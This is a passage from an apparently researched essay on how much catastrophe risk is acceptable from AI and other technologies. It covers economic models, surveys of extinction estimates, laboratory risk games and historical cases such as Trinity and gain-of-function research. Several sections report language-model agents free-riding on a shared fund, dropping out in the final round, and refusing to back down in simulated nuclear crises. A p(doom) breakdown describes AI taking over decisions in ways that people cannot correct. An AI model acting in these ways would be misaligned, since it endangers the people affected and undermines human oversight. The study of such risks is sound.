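Giving weight to future generations normally lowers the acceptable risk. In Jones's second model, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, caring more about the future cuts the extinction risk worth accepting for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk.

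The last row of the table is an exception. If AI also lengthens the lives of everyone born later, concern for the future raises the acceptable risk to about 91%. That calculation discounts the future with AI at 0.05% a year and the future without it at 0.55%, which makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much. Jones gave a simpler case that doesn't depend on such a small difference in discount rates. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, the number alive at any time doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%.

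Both results compare launching AI now with never launching it. If a later, safer launch is possible, future generations can have the longer lives without taking that risk, and they lose very little from a delay of a few decades. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future people if the delays made extinction less likely. But someone aged 85 can't wait that long, so the interests of people now alive and people not yet born conflict most over timing.

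### What people think the danger is

Most surveys measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, not how likely it would have to be before they objected. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, including a question about how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Roussel and colleagues note that between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

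Answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced considerably by then.

More recent forecasts come from Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Some of the experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

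Surveys do not consistently show that the public expects worse outcomes than experts do. When the same panel was asked about a smaller event, causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the public's estimate was 35% and the median expert's was 62%. In earlier research, however, Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a poll of 3,543 people, a quarter of whom thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within twenty years. Respondents could agree with that whether they put the probability at 1% or 90%.

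A further difficulty is that an overall probability of doom is not the risk of building the technology. Growiec and Prettner break it into the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃) and, if they don't, that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄):

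p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the overall probability of catastrophe is 19%. That figure includes a 50% chance that such AI won't arrive. For somebody deciding whether to build it, the relevant figure is 37.5%, the probability of catastrophe if it is built. Two people who both put the overall probability at 20% may therefore disagree widely about how dangerous it would be to build such AI.

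Actors may accept different levels of risk partly because they picture AI differently. Growiec and Prettner cite a survey by Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), as showing that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent people might not be able to control. Part of the disagreement came from differences in how familiar the experts were with the main ideas in AI safety.

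### What people say they would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the 933 people in a 2025 Australian survey would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, the 20 extra years alone would justify a 33% risk. This suggests that about half the public would accept less than a thirtieth of the risk that someone maximising their own life expectancy would.

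Respondents who refused might doubt that the benefits would arrive, care about people not yet born, or object to gambling with other people's lives. They may also think it worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die separately. Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction exactly like the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledged that many people would not see the two as equivalent. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by refusing. Up to half the sample may also have been willing to take a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the public has no single risk tolerance to compare with the companies'.

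In the same survey, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a fifty-year delay. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone, and everyone otherwise has the same yearly chance of dying, set to match Bostrom's average of 40 years left. An immediate launch then gives an expected 1,330 years of life, and a ten-year wait gives about 1,090, because 22% of people would die while waiting. But waiting gives a longer expected life to anyone with less than about a 5% chance of dying during that decade. That includes most young and middle-aged adults in a rich country, so many of the 80% could have been choosing in their own interest.

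Of the respondents, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a flight at one in 30 million, with about 150 deaths a year worldwide, and calculates that forecasters' estimates make AI at least 4,000 times as dangerous. That corresponds to 600,000 expected deaths a year, or a yearly chance of about one in 13,000 that all eight billion people die. Limiting AI to 150 expected deaths a year would require a yearly extinction risk below one in 53 million. Probably few respondents had such a number in mind, and probably no one could show that an AI system met it. They more likely meant that AI should be as safe as things they already trust.

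Under American and European certification guidance, any failure that would probably destroy an airliner should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and one in 100,000 a year for a large early release of radioactivity. A meltdown would be a far smaller disaster than the AI catastrophes whose probability AI researchers estimate at several per cent. In an expert survey covered by the news report *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, experts gave five of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even with practical safeguards. Neil Thompson, the director of the research group MIT FutureTech, said in the report that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat that level of risk as intolerable.

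Other evidence points the same way but gives no threshold. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Spending is another clue. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated that the value usually placed on a life implies paying $100,000 per person, more than a year's average output, to remove a 1% risk of death. He also noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a 0.3% risk of death from Covid. That was only about a tenth of what the same value of life would imply, but far more than anyone spends on making AI safe.

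### People who expect disaster and carry on

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed and personally estimated the risk at more than 10% within the next ten years, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), Hubinger considered the danger from existing models low and was worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself.

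Another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that concern about extinction rose with seniority, according to Fortune (2026). Company heads' published estimates fit that description. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25% and Elon Musk of xAI at 10–30%. Growiec and Prettner put Sam Altman of OpenAI in roughly the same range and note that all three have kept developing AI anyway. These numbers come from interviews, and the speakers may have meant different outcomes over different periods.

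With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, a 10–25% risk is above every break-even risk Jones calculates for AI that brings only wealth, and below every one for AI that also doubles lifespans. A company head who expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore go ahead at 20% with ordinary attitudes to risk. One who expects only enormous riches would need a higher tolerance for risk, close to logarithmic utility, or a private gain that outweighed everyone else's loss.

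Hubinger's estimate can also be used in Jones's first model. A risk of exactly 10% over a decade averages slightly more than 1% a year. At that rate and 10% growth, a planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 would run the AI for about four years, and one with logarithmic utility would run it for about 35. Neither planner would start running the AI if the risk were above roughly 15% a decade.

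But a high estimate from someone who stays in the industry doesn't show a high risk tolerance. Coxon and Hubinger agreed that the danger was grave, and one left while the other stayed. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Suppose the world faces a 20% risk with a particular company in the race. If the risk would be 21% without the company, because less careful rivals would lead, then even someone who accepted no extra risk would keep working there. If the risk would be 15% without the company, staying means accepting five extra percentage points of risk for whatever the company hopes to gain. An outsider sees the same behaviour in both cases, and, as in Tan's model, several companies may each believe that their own presence lowers the risk.

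To measure tolerance directly, one would have to ask company heads what probability of catastrophe would make them stop if their rivals stopped too. None of the estimates they have given includes this threshold. Two company heads could both estimate the risk at 25%, though one would stop at 5% if rivals did too and the other only at 50%. They call for different remedies, because the first needs assurance that rivals will stop, while the second would continue even if they did.

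## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Company heads may not know what level of risk would make them stop, and those who do know might not say. Experimenters can instead put people in a game where one player's choice affects everyone, pay them according to the result, and see what they do. Many of these games imitate solar geoengineering, because economists wanted to know whether people behave like the free driver in Weitzman's theory. More recent games imitate AI races or replace the people with AI agents.

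### Free driving in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 144 students in Bologna. The students worked in pairs, with each pair representing a country, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. In the main part of the experiment, each group had six of these two-person teams. Two teams wanted the group to produce 2 units in total, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. In every round, each team received 150 tokens and could produce up to 15 units at 4 tokens each. It then lost 10 tokens for every unit the group's total was above or below the level it wanted.

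A team that wants a total of 10 gains 6 tokens from each unit it adds until the total reaches 10, so it should keep producing while the others produce nothing. The group's combined earnings are highest, at 716 tokens, when the total is 6, and drop to 620, or 87% of the maximum, when the total is 10.

The six groups that played this version averaged 9.8 and earned 82% of the maximum. The teams that wanted 10 did 86% of the production and earned the most, about 115 tokens a round, compared with 70 for the teams that wanted 2.

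Another six groups could also produce negative units, which cancelled other teams' production. Their average total was almost exactly 6, yet they earned only 34% of the maximum. Theory predicted 67%, because teams would waste tokens on efforts that cancelled out. Most of the extra loss came from large swings in the total, which was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in 23%, and at least 15 in 16%. Earnings fell from 70 tokens to 33 even for the teams that wanted a total of 2, which the power to cancel should have protected.

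For catastrophe risk, the nearest equivalent to cancelling might be rivals sabotaging each other's projects. These results suggest that such sabotage could do more damage than the free driving it was meant to stop.

In *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar game with 192 participants at the University of Wyoming. This time individuals made the decisions, in groups of three whose members wanted 2, 6 and 10 units. The groups changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The player who wanted 10 produced only 6.4 units on average, well below the predicted 10. But the other two, who were predicted to produce nothing, produced 1.2 and 2.4, and the total still came to 10.0.

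The other players produced 3.6 units, so the free driver had to produce only 6.4 to bring the total to 10. Someone who looked only at the free driver's output would have thought it fairly moderate, but the group ended up exactly where the free driver wanted it.

In another version, the largest contribution counted instead of the sum. The free driver then produced 9.1 units and the average outcome was 9.5, while the group wasted about 6 units. Giving the players unequal budgets reduced the total slightly, to 9.15. When players could cancel each other's production, the average was again close to 6, but groups earned only between 25% and 50% of the maximum.

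### Paying the free driver to hold back

If the free driver gains less than the others lose, the others could pay it to stop. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, let teams in the Bologna game make such offers. Offers were binding, so a team that met an offer's terms received the money automatically. In one version, any team could make an offer to any other. In a simpler version, only the teams that wanted 2 or 6 could make offers, and they had to choose from a short list of amounts and production levels.

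Cutting the total from 10 to 6 costs each of the two free drivers 32 tokens, because each loses 40 by missing its preferred level but saves 8 on production. Together they need at least 64 tokens to agree. Each of the other four teams gains 40 from the cut, so the four could easily pay for the deal together, but none could profitably pay for it alone. If two of them paid 34 each, those two would come out 6 tokens ahead and the other two 40 ahead, so each team has a reason to let the others pay.

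The table compares the four versions for groups of six teams.

| What teams could do | Average total (6 is best) | Share of maximum earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Produce only | 9.8 | 82% |
| Produce and make any offer | 9.5 | 85% |
| Produce and choose from a short list of offers | 8.2 | 88% |
| Produce and cancel others' production | 6.0 | 34% |

Choosing offers freely made no statistically clear difference, while choosing from the short list helped modestly. Even with the short list, payments went through only 28% of the time in groups of six, compared with 48% in groups of two. Many offers could not benefit both sides, and teams turned down some that could.

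So an arrangement that works in theory can fail because the people who want restraint can't coordinate. Cautious principals who wanted to pay a risk-tolerant company to slow down would face the same difficulty. There would probably be more than four of them, and they would probably agree less about the price.

### A gamble that one player can take for everyone

When production was too high, the players in those games lost a few tokens, but they could not be ruined. The game in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) was closer to a shared catastrophe. Groups of four started with 200 tokens between them and faced a threat to whatever they kept. Each token a player gave to a common fund protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so 100 tokens removed the threat completely.

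If the fund fell short, any one player could deploy a risky technology for the whole group at no cost. Everyone kept all their remaining tokens if it worked and lost them all if it failed. The players knew the chance of success from the start.

The earlier formula for risk tolerance, g/(g + L), shows when deploying the technology is worth the risk. If a group has given 80 tokens, its members are sure of keeping 80% of what they have left without deploying it. Deploying it could gain them the other 20% or lose them the 80%, so a player who weighs outcomes by their probability should accept a chance of failure of up to 20%.

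Of the 104 participants, 48 played with the technology and 56 without it. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the four players decide independently.

| Chance that the technology works | Average fund | Players who chose to deploy it | Chance that at least one of four would |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 78 | – | – |
| 90% | 65 | 80% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 93 | 15% | 49% |
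| 30% | 92 | 3% | 12% |
| 10% | 95 | 7% | 25% |

At a 50% chance of ruin, 85% of players held back, but about half of all groups would have contained someone who went ahead. Even when the technology had a 90% chance of failing, players chose to deploy it in 6 of 88 decisions. Some of these choices may have been mistakes, or made out of boredom or annoyance with the group, but whatever the reason, the other three players would have lost their tokens if the technology failed.

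The threat also changed what cautious players did. When the technology was dangerous, groups gave more to the fund and more often removed the need for the technology. They reached 100 tokens in 29% of rounds with the technology and 8% without it. This is like the "anti-driver" incentive in the model by McEvoy and colleagues, with the fund in place of emissions cuts. However, players willing to gamble could give less and still benefit from what the cautious players contributed.

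### Why people take risks in a race

In the game with the risky technology, one willing player was enough to put everyone at risk. A race game gives every player a reason to take risks, so researchers can use it to test whether the people who take them are unusually risk-tolerant.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 338 participants who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

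A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, would predict their behaviour. The data supported neither prediction. A rival's last move was a better predictor. The regression coefficient for an unsafe move by the rival was 0.61, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. For a player who had just played safe and was level in the race, that would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%.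 Players who were ahead were less likely to take risks, although this result was only just significant.

These patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the original predictions failed, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect. They also added the 10% condition after registering their plan for the other two.

Ordinary attitudes to risk can explain much of the unsafe play. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and gets 50 points. A player who makes one unsafe move wins 100 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so the expected score is 90. But if both players always choose unsafe development, each has a 90% chance of losing everything.

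The experiment therefore weakens the claim that the danger comes mainly from reckless individuals. If its findings carry over to real races, replacing a bold company head with a cautious one might make little difference while a rival is still racing. Evidence about what rivals are doing, or a rule that binds every company, might have a larger effect.

Individuals may still matter, however. People who chose unsafe development in the first round tended to do so later too, which suggests a lasting difference between people that the gambles didn't measure. Copying can also increase one reckless person's influence. Two players who both start safe and then copy each other's last move will stay safe for the whole race, but if one starts unsafe, they will take turns being unsafe until the race ends.

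The regression also describes typical players, but the survival of a world with many principals may depend on the most extreme one. If one person in a thousand would take any gamble, a random sample of 338 people would have a 71% chance of including no such person.

A game in which losses are private also cannot settle what people would do about a shared catastrophe, which would ruin winners and losers alike. Setbacks affected only players who won or tied, so a player who expected to lose had nothing to fear from unsafe moves. This may partly explain why people took more risks when they were behind.

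In the experiment, a player who chose safety was not exposed to the rival's risks. If the rival's setback could ruin both, the safe player might decide that caution was pointless, as players do in Tan's model of the race. Or the player might work harder to keep the total risk down, as players did when their group had access to the risky technology. Researchers could test this by running the same race but having a setback for either player wipe out both.

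### What attitudes to risk AI agents have

Principals may leave more of these choices to AI agents, which could bring risk attitudes of their own. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how far returns usually stray from the average. The models had to name their choice at once, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster then estimated how much each model disliked risk by fitting its choices to the formula

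value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. To see what this means, take a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. By the formula, the boldest model would accept a standard deviation of 20% if the return rose to about 6%. The most cautious would want about 9%. Two people who gave the same vague instruction to different models could therefore end up with quite different investments.

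The models ranked portfolios fairly consistently, but irrelevant details affected how strongly they preferred one to another. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than the first two could change the odds of a model choosing one of those two over the other.

Training changed these attitudes easily. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model, whose weights anyone can download, towards two values of β below its original value of about 0.009. On new portfolios, the model's β was 0.000087 when the target was 0.0001 and 0.00456 when the target was 0.0045. In the example above, the original model would have required a return of about 8% to accept the riskier portfolio, while the more risk-tolerant trained version would have required barely more than 5%. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) also reports that further training on multiple-choice questions about financial, economic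 and operational risks can shift models' risk preferences.

A model's default caution is therefore weak protection against a risk-tolerant owner who can retrain it. The same methods could make an agent more faithful to a cautious owner if the owner noticed that it needed correcting, but owners may be poor judges of that. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares agents that learn from a person's choices with agents that follow the person's stated preferences. Learning from choices worked at least as well for about three quarters of participants. But when participants decided which agent should act for them, only 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not clearly better than guessing.

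### Agents that face a shared loss

Choosing a portfolio affects only the investor. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a game where each agent's choices affected whether the whole group could lose its savings. Six agents started with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds an agent could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's savings with probability p.

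If each agent contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Meeting the target therefore leaves the group better off on average only when p is above 50%. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups met the target half the time when the risk was 90% and never when it was 10%.

Four of the five models gave roughly 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and giving could only cost them money. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that they cared only about their own final payoff. The table shows the average contribution per agent, out of 40.

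| Model | No goal stated, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Claude and Gemini gave the same at 10% risk as at 90%, which might reflect a strong aversion to losing everything. The instruction hardly changed what Grok gave. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which choice paid more at each level of risk, but their contributions barely changed with it. An owner's stated goal can therefore change one model's behavior a lot and another's hardly at all, and an agent may not make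 the higher-paying choice even when it can identify it.

Models playing AI race games make related mistakes. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares seven models with human players and reports that a model could recall the rules well but keep poor track of the race and miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving it the correct arithmetic could change its later moves. An agent may therefore take a large risk only because it miscalculated.

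One unreliable agent could also make a careful group fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always met the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round and the others had contributed exactly their share. Groups of Claude or Grok agents gave more than they needed and could absorb the shortfall. A fully used risk budget would be fragile in the same way, since one principal that exceeded its allowance would put everyone over the limit.

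The agents that contributed the least ended up with the most, because agents in the same group face the same catastrophe. Unless ruin is certain, an agent that contributes less than another in its group always has the higher expected payoff. Huynh and colleagues simulated people repeatedly replacing poorer agents with copies of richer ones. In a population of only six, this favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups then met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the models were picked at random.

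In a population of thirty split into many different groups, selection favoured Gemini instead at moderate and high risk. Agents that let their groups fail did worse than agents in groups that succeeded. Selection can work against such agents only if other groups survive to be copied, and no group would survive a shared catastrophe.

Agents can make groups safer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which people chose or programmed agents to play a collective-risk game for them. Groups that used agents succeeded significantly more often, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather have played the game themselves, possibly because the gains had been very unequal.

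Results also vary with the kind of game. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, GovSim, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource they shared. Agents that contribute too much to a common fund may therefore still overuse a shared resource.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports simulations in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and believable threats on both sides made conflict escalate faster. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence.

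In Wei Dai's button game, a reckless player wins because the cautious one surrenders. A blackmailer would have had much less to gain from these agents, but their refusal to back down also made disaster more likely. If principals used such agents and knew how the agents behaved, the principals might make fewer threats, though each threat would be more dangerous.

### Small stakes and rare disasters

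In the Bologna experiment, an unwanted unit of production cost a team 10 tokens, worth five euro cents, and participants earned about €20. In the game with the risky technology, ruin meant losing the tokens from one round, and only one of the twelve rounds, picked at random, counted towards their pay.

The experiments' small stakes probably matter least for questions about strategy. A free driver has the same reason to push the total up whether a unit is worth five cents or five billion dollars, as long as the gains and losses stay in proportion. So the experiments are reasonable evidence that people notice such incentives and that others react to them. They are much weaker evidence of how large a risk anyone would accept, because somebody who would bet $20 at even odds might refuse a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

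The risks in these games were also far higher than those principals might argue over. Disasters had to be fairly common for participants to take them seriously within an hour or two. If the risky technology had failed only 0.1% of the time, and somebody had deployed it in all 144 group rounds, the chance of even one failure would have been 13%. Most participants would have left thinking it was safe to deploy.

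Repeated rounds give people a chance to learn from disasters, which a shared catastrophe would not. In the Bologna groups that could cancel each other's production, the losses from wild swings shrank as teams gained experience, but never disappeared. Early rounds may therefore be a better guide than the average across rounds to how people would act if they had only one chance. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy partly addressed this problem by not revealing whether the technology had worked until the session was over. Experimenters could go further by ending the session after the first disaster and paying no one.

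AI agents make rare events easier to study because they can play far more games than people can. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games, enough to produce about four disasters on average at a risk of 0.1% per game. The agents had no real savings to lose, so the games can't show how they would feel about ruin, if they would feel anything. The results predict what agents would do only if they act the same way when they control something valuable. That is uncertain, since even within the game, rewording the instructions changed how often Qwen dropped out in the last round.

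## Cases from science, weapons and climate intervention

Experimenters can repeat tests that involve small losses, but the historical cases below had far larger stakes and each happened only once. In each one, a single person, laboratory, company or government could expose many others to a lasting risk, usually with no agreed limit on that risk.

### A few rabbits

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in south-eastern Australia, asked his family in England to send him rabbits to hunt. Twenty-four reached Melbourne on Christmas Day. By 1865 Austin reported having killed 20,000 on his estate. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the rabbits' spread, at about 100 kilometres a year, as the fastest of any introduced mammal on record. Rabbits still cost Australian farming around $200 million a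 year, and *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* reports that they affect 322 threatened species.

Bostrom and colleagues use Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because many people could have introduced rabbits and he took it upon himself to do so. The only risk assessment they quote is his own reported remark that "a few rabbits could do little harm". They don't mention anyone objecting, and there was little obvious reason to object. Settlers had been bringing in rabbits since 1788, and hardly any had spread beyond where their owners kept them.

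Genetics helps explain why Austin's rabbits were different. Alves and colleagues analysed 62 mainland Australian rabbits and found that 57 belonged to one closely related group spread across the continent. They traced this group to the part of England where Austin was born. Earlier settlers had mostly brought domestic rabbits, some with floppy ears and fancy coats. Austin's shipment included wild rabbits, which were probably better at surviving outdoors.

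In *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* (2022), lead author Joel Alves called the invasion a reminder that one person can do devastating environmental damage. But others had been introducing rabbits for 70 years before Austin did, and his were only slightly different. Their experience was a poor guide to his risk, and it would have been a weak one even if the rabbits had been identical. If each introduction had a 2% chance of starting an invasion, there would be about a one-in-four chance that 70 in a row caused none.

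### Whether the air would burn

In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb considered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. The heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen. In the Scientific American interview *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that his colleagues Edward Teller and Robert Oppenheimer were soon convinced this wouldn't happen. Emil Konopinski later worked out in detail why it wouldn't.

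*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes the analysis that Konopinski and colleagues wrote in 1946, the year after the first test. They found no reason to expect the reaction to spread, but noted a "distant probability" that the process might be more complicated than their calculations allowed, and recommended further work. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

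In a 1959 article, the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. According to the article, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced this figure. When asked about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

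Still, Compton never corrected the story, so Kent inferred that he considered three in a million roughly acceptable in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone born later. People alive at the time could not object because the project was secret. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets hours before the test on whether it would destroy the world. General Groves, who ran the project, was displeased at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves.

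Half a century later, physicists were no closer to agreeing on what risk was acceptable. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. One group also used astronomical evidence to argue that the risk over ten years was below two in 100 million, and wrote that the collider could therefore run safely for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, running the collider for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

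Kent argued that existing radiation policy implied a limit of about one in a million billion per year, even for someone very tolerant of risk who gave no weight to future generations. That is three billion times stricter than Compton's reported threshold. Kent wanted acceptable limits agreed well before any experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. But hardly anybody can be that sure of a scientific argument, so his limit might rule out experiments that are safe.

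### Making viruses more transmissible

Flu researchers argued in public about the risks of their work. Several laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, partly to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) reported in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that 22 virologists wanted to do similar work on another deadly strain, H7N9, and that no international rules existed for deciding whether they should. By 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified in this way.

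Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who favoured tighter controls, used records of laboratory infections to estimate that each laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had done some of the H5N1 experiments, started from the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, he concluded that such a pandemic would happen once every 33 billion years.

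The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research at between 0.002% and 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies the result by four to include other countries. The table compares the estimates, with Lipsitch and Inglesby's applied to 14 laboratories.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic in a year | Chance in ten years |
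|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, 14 laboratories | 0.14% to 1.4% | 1.4% to 13% |
| Based on Gryphon Scientific, worldwide | 0.016% to 0.8% | 0.16% to 7.7% |
| Fouchier | 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 3.3 billion |

An agreed risk limit would not have settled this dispute. If the limit had been a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a pandemic per laboratory, Fouchier's estimate would have put his work about 33,000 times below it, while the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby would have put a typical laboratory 100 times above it. A risk limit therefore also needs somebody with the authority to decide which estimate counts, preferably someone other than the researcher proposing the experiment.

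The United States has since restricted research by type instead of relying on numerical risk estimates. A policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July bars federal funding for work that could make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by making it more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review borderline projects. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, even if nothing escapes. This risk limit applies only to people who want federal funding. According to the policy, stopping such work at every American institution would require a new law.

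Microbiologists objected that the ban could itself lead to deaths. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes an officer of their professional society, who wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Even Lipsitch worried that the policy might be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The report adds that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

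### Private attempts to cool the planet

Solar geoengineering is the standard example of the free-driver problem in theory and in laboratory games, but the private companies that have tried it are still tiny. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons in Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking the government. In response, Mexico announced a ban on such experiments early the next year. A better-funded company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles and said it would use them only under government direction.

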